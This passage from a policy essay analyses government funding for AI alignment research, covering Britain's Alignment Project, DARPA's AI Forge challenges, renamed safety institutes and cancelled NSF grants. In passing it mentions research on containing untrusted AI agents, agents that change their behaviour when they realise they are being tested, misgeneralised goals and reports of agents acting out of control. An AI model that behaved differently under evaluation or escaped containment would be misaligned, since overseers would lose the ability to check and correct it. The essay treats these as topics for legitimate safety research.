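Money may be part of the explanation. In February, the government said £27 million was available to the fund. In a parliamentary answer in March, the AI minister called it a consortium distributing "up to £27m" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). According to the August page, the first round alone awarded more than £27 million. If so, a second round of the same size would have needed entirely new money, equal to about 40% of the institute's £66 million annual budget (Mint, *AI oversight*).

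The institute had also lost some of the people who ran the fund. In June 2026, Irving and two members of its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, announced a new non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, an alignment organisation. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the non-profit's first name, Sequent. It is now called Resolution. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left the institute for family reasons, because his partner was better off in the United States. The departures came between the promise and the change of plan, and a fund that gave every project access to an in-house expert would have been difficult to run without these researchers. No one involved has said that the departures ended the second round.

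Irving also said that the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, which makes such losses hard to recover from. Both British programmes show that governments can appoint an expert to choose alignment projects, but there are few such experts and they are in demand elsewhere.

No public fund has taken the Alignment Project's place. The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened earlier, in March 2025, gives up to £200,000 for research on AI security, including misuse and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* says the fund normally pays monthly in arrears if recipients report on their milestones. Azoulay and colleagues found similar terms less productive than the Hughes institute's long, flexible appointments.

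Private money arrived much faster. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised $108 million, plus $52 million if Resolution meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. The $108 million alone is three times the size of the Alignment Project.

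Resolution won't do the same job, however. Irving described the institute's alignment work as a bet on building the field, and Resolution as a move towards automating research with AI. Its founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, mostly experienced researchers. They don't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and admit that this could reduce opportunities for such people. They have a small budget for grants to others. A university economist new to alignment had a better chance of getting a grant from the public fund.

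Neither the NSF programme nor the Alignment Project has led to a lasting series of grants. This weakens one of the main arguments for government money, which is that it lasts. Permanent university posts would have been more secure, but neither programme was set up to create them.

### Did the field have to mature first?

An opponent of early public funding could accept that the Alignment Project issued a good call for proposals and still deny that this is evidence about what such funding would have done in 2016. The project's staff learned the subject in private organisations. Irving, for instance, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. The institute referred applicants to lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit. OpenAI had paid for Barnes's debate experiments. On this view, private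 money grew the field for a decade, and the government then copied the results.

The objection is right that the call could not have been this detailed in 2016. Nobody could have listed the known obstacles to debate, because researchers had not yet tried it, and there were no language models to test for hidden goals. A fund that wanted to give each of 60 projects an expert adviser would have needed more advisers than the field could spare.

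But the two guiding questions depend little on anything that happened after 2015. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already divided the possible solutions in nearly the same way, into methods that limit what a system can do and methods that shape its goals. Some of the academic tools were older. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, another member of the advisory board, helped found the study of how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much more powerful prover. A well-informed official in 2016 could have asked complexity theorists to apply this work to AI, although it is uncertain how many would have responded.

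The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants give some idea of what such a call would have produced. The institute's call for proposals was less precise than the Alignment Project's, but roughly half of the technical projects addressed alignment. The government could also have turned to at least one suitable expert, Stuart Russell, whom the NSF had already consulted.

A mature field did not guarantee well-directed government funding either. By 2023, when the NSF wrote its call, the field had hundreds of researchers and a large literature, yet the NSF still spent most of the money on machines and control. The British institute did better two years later with a narrower question, fewer demands for validation, staff who knew the subject and the ability to accept applicants from abroad. Only some of these advantages depended on a decade of private funding.

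The objection also doesn't show that the funding had to be private. The 2025 call needed experienced researchers and several years of failed experiments, and a public programme in 2016 could have paid for some of both. It would have had to start small, because there were only a few dozen alignment researchers in the world, and closely supervising even ten projects would have taken up a good part of their time.

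## US calls since 2025: AI Forge and national security

In July 2025, the month the Alignment Project opened in Britain, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a set of policies to speed up American AI development and keep it ahead of China's. One short passage covered subjects that alignment researchers had long wanted governments to fund. Officials wrote that nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular output, which makes such models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They asked DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). They also wanted the next federal AI research plan to prioritise these subjects, and proposed hackathons in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

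### The terms of AI Forge

DARPA and the NSF announced the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026. Their partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. In January, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had met to agree on what needed research. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out the resulting list of 15 challenges, five on each subject. The list will change every six months.

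DARPA told universities to expect several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. For the first cycle, the organisers capped awards at $1.5 million plus computing costs, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public website. Eight awards of that size a year would cost $12 million before computing costs, near the bottom of the range for the reference programme. AI Forge is therefore about as large as the programme the United States might have started in 2016, but its purpose is military.

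Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell's centre would have to compete with every computer security group on campus, and the university would have good reason to back the proposal that looked most likely to please the armed forces. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and only citizens and permanent residents can lead a team, whereas the Alignment Project took applications from 42 countries. But AI Forge asks winners to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so researchers elsewhere should be able to use it.

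In August 2026 the programme's website showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first cycle has since closed, but the programme does not appear to have announced any winners. If all 129 institutions applied and four won, the success rate would be about 3%, similar to the share of requests that Lightspeed Grants could meet in 2023.

### What DARPA means by control

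Safety researchers usually use "AI control" for containing a system that may have bad goals, without relying on changing them. DARPA uses the term for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which includes specifying goals, correcting unintended behaviour and overseeing systems as they become more capable. This is much closer to what researchers call alignment. Someone working on alignment could apply under the heading of control without changing their research.

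DARPA also names two standard alignment problems. The first is goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people wanted, as with the system that tampers with its reward sensor. The second is goal misgeneralisation, which DARPA describes as a learned capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers normally use the term for almost the reverse, a system that stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

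DARPA's wording better describes an agent that started falling into pits. It also describes a vision system that misses stop signs in snow, so a robustness group could cite the definition in its proposal. But the rest of the passage is about pursuing intended outcomes, and a reviewer who knew the subject would probably notice the difference.

AI Forge defines control mostly by the operator's intent, and the operator may be a soldier or an intelligence analyst. A system that carried out an unlawful order exactly as given would meet this definition. Alignment with designers' intentions has the same weakness, because designers can intend harm too. Researchers who want to make AI safe for everyone may not want to solve the technical problem for a military customer, even though DARPA has not distorted it by choosing a military operator.

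### Which challenges are on target?

Work on containing a system with bad goals counts as on target below, as it did in the count of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants.

| | Challenges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On target | Understanding how agents form goals and plans; judging scientific work beyond human expertise; models that follow intent and ask for help when unsure; containing untrusted agents; correcting agents while they work | 5 |
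| Could be either | Finding the internal causes of a decision; tracing slow failures from outside the model; automating explanations; tests that predict behaviour in use | 4 |
| Off target | Tracking where a system's components came from; five challenges on resisting attack | 6 |

On this count, between a third and 60% of AI Forge's challenges are on target, compared with 9–18% of the projects funded in the NSF's first round of safety awards in 2023. AI Forge's share could fall once projects are funded, because the winners may cluster around the easier topics, as the NSF's did.

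The challenge on scientific work fits the definition of alignment best, although DARPA lists it under interpretability. It is about how people can check an AI system's results when the system knows more than they do, and its description mentions scalable oversight, the field's name for this problem. One of the three proposals imagined for the NSF's call, a theory of overseeing smarter systems, would fit this topic well. Another challenge concerns agents that change their behaviour when they realise they are being tested. Hardly anyone was studying this when the NSF wrote its call.

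The programme's aims suit alignment researchers less well. DARPA hopes the research will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director of the NSF, expects it to "propel advancements in AI capabilities". One of the robustness challenges concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA holds that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks. Applicants can propose ways to make them more secure, but a project to study whether anyone should use them at all would have little chance of being funded. John Wentworth's fear that public money would speed up capabilities research applies more directly to AI Forge than to the NSF's earlier programme, which refused proposals whose safety benefits came mainly from better performance.

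Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, argues that public money is necessary because the market will not solve these problems by itself. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026) contrasts companies' interest in speed and usefulness with the armed forces' need for systems they can trust under attack. The federal task force of 2016 also favoured subjects that industry was likely to neglect. But AI companies have their own interpretability and control teams, and they are most likely to neglect specifically military problems, such as keeping an agent from moving secrets between classification levels. If DARPA applies Marge's argument strictly, it could move the programme away from the alignment problems that civilian and military users share.

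The second list of challenges does not show such a move. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, with a new heading for assurance. Only two of the nine concern resistance to attack, compared with five of the 15 in the first list. Judging by their titles, at least four appear relevant to alignment, including a new one on controlling AI systems that do research and development autonomously. Under "control", DARPA now asks whether people can maintain "effective authority over agents" as automated capabilities grow, which is closer to what safety researchers mean by the word.

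### What a team can do in a year

A one-year project suits research that can start immediately on an existing model. For example, an experienced interpretability group could look for the internal causes of one kind of mistake, alter them and see whether the mistake disappears. Short projects also limit the damage when the technology changes. DARPA can drop an outdated challenge at the next revision, whereas ARIA had to cancel a major part of Safeguarded AI.

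AI Forge's funding is generous for the time available. The NSF's safety grants averaged about $1 million, and at least two last three years, so an AI Forge winner could spend more than four times as much per year. However, $1.5 million is well below Myers's figure of $4 million for redirecting an established biologist, and a professor who moved into alignment for this money might have to move back a year later. Most applicants will therefore probably be people whose work already resembles an AI Forge challenge.

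Doctoral students fit this schedule badly. A group that hired a student for a four-year doctorate would need to win three more awards in a row. Even with a one-in-three chance each time, its chance of winning all three would be under 4%, so it would need other money to keep the student. Postdocs and experienced engineers are easier to employ for a year, but hiring them would do little to reduce the field's shortage of trained people.

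A year is also short for research that may not work. Teams must demonstrate their results to the council that chose them, and a complexity theorist who spent the year learning why a promising oversight method fails might have little to demonstrate. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's terms were much more lenient. A group can reapply to AI Forge with a revised idea, but only if it still matches a challenge on the new list.

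Limited access to models may further restrict some projects. DARPA promises universities access to frontier models and large amounts of computing. Under Marge's plan, companies provide credits for using their models, but credits normally let researchers send questions and read answers without seeing the model's internal activity. A team studying internal causes would need deeper access or a model whose parameters are public.

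### New names for the safety institutes

In February 2025, before AI Forge began, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its staff were not looking at freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The change made the institute unlikely to fund fairness research, but it did no visible harm to alignment research, since the Alignment Project opened five months later.

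The American institute changed its name to CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from an advocacy group, gives a more hopeful interpretation, that the institute has the same core mission under a new name.

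In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nick Bostrom and other alignment researchers had used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The term is now the title of NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), whose illustration includes a steering wheel and a factory arm. In Washington the word now covers technologies such as driverless cars, much as "nanotechnology" came to mean research on materials rather than what Drexler had meant by it.

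The center's remit narrowed as its name changed. CAISSI's evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Much alignment research concerns dangers that nobody can demonstrate until more capable systems exist. Public reports of AI agents acting out of control may now have made some of those dangers demonstrable enough for CAISSI to evaluate.

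CAISSI is in a weak position. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. NIST has still released the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI.

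These troubles won't necessarily stop AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF lead, but they show how little protection a small public body has when its subject becomes politically important. The centre's budget is about the same as the reference programme's was at its lowest.

### The grants the NSF ended in 2025

Changing a name disrupts researchers' work much less than losing a grant halfway through. From April 2025 the NSF ended more than 1,000 grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. It singled out work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and on misinformation and disinformation. Courts later restored some grants.

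The NSF chose disinformation as a funding topic in 2021, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen modeled her AI safety campaign on that success. Under the next administration, the same subject became a reason to cancel grants. Fairness research was also vulnerable, because a study of whether a hiring model treats groups equally is easy to classify as work on diversity. In its AI Action Plan, the White House called for removing references to diversity and misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk, while also calling for research on interpretability and control.

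Alignment research was therefore less exposed to this political change than fairness research. An early programme that had drifted from alignment towards fairness, as critics of public funding feared, would have been more vulnerable in 2025. Officials looking for grants to cancel might not have distinguished its alignment projects from its fairness projects, because both would have shared one name and one budget. A narrow call, such as the one on interpretability that Evan Murphy suggested in 2022, would have given them less to object to.

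### Would an earlier programme have survived?

Money spent early is less vulnerable to cuts by a later government than money promised for the future. An American programme that began in 2016 with $10 million a year would have spent $90 million by the end of 2024, and five cohorts of students on four-year doctorates could have finished by then. Cancelling it in 2025 would have hurt the students still in training, but the graduates would have kept what they had learned, and professors with permanent posts would have kept their jobs.

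An earlier federal alignment programme would first have had to survive the change of president in 2017. The NSF's Smart and Autonomous Systems programme dropped ethics from its opening description in 2018. But when the first Trump administration revised the federal AI research plan in 2019, officials kept a discussion of the long-term alignment of AI with human values. Few politicians opposed alignment research then, partly because few had heard of it. A programme with a modest budget and a technical name could probably have continued, though its managers might have had to describe it as work on reliability or competition with China.

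Such a description can change the research. A manager who defends a programme to Congress as a way to make military systems reliable will find it easier to fund reliability next year. DARPA's earlier programmes on explanation, assurance and robustness show how much an agency's mission can shape what it funds. A programme could therefore survive a change of government and still lose much of its alignment work. Britain's institute has fared better. A Conservative government founded it, a Labour government renamed it, and it then spent more on alignment than before. But the institute is only a few years old, and it soon shelved plans for a second round of the Alignment Project.

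### Private money can disappear too

Supporters of government funding can reply that private funding is at least as fragile. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund accounted for nearly a third of the money that it and Open Philanthropy together committed to AI safety, but it closed before the year ended. Grantees did not have enough warning to plan for the closure, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money from some organisations that had received FTX grants. By contrast, a researcher whose NSF grant ends early loses the remaining payments but does not normally have to return money already spent on the project.

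The FTX collapse was an extreme case. The larger donor, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported the field for a decade, longer than any government programme on alignment has lasted. That record is somewhat reassuring, but much of the field would suffer if the donor changed its priorities.

Public and private funding are likely to fail for different reasons. A cryptocurrency fraud ended the FTX fund, and a change of government led to the NSF terminations. If each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, a student who needs four years of support has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of finishing without a gap with one funder. With two independent funders, the chance rises to 96% (0.99⁴), assuming that either would cover the full cost if the other withdrew and that any funder that withdraws is replaced before the next year begins.

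In practice, an embarrassing failure in alignment research could drive both funders away at once, and a foundation might be unable to take over a large government programme at short notice. If public money in 2015 had persuaded Open Philanthropy that AI risk was no longer neglected, the field would have swapped one main funder for another, and its students would still have had a 66% chance.
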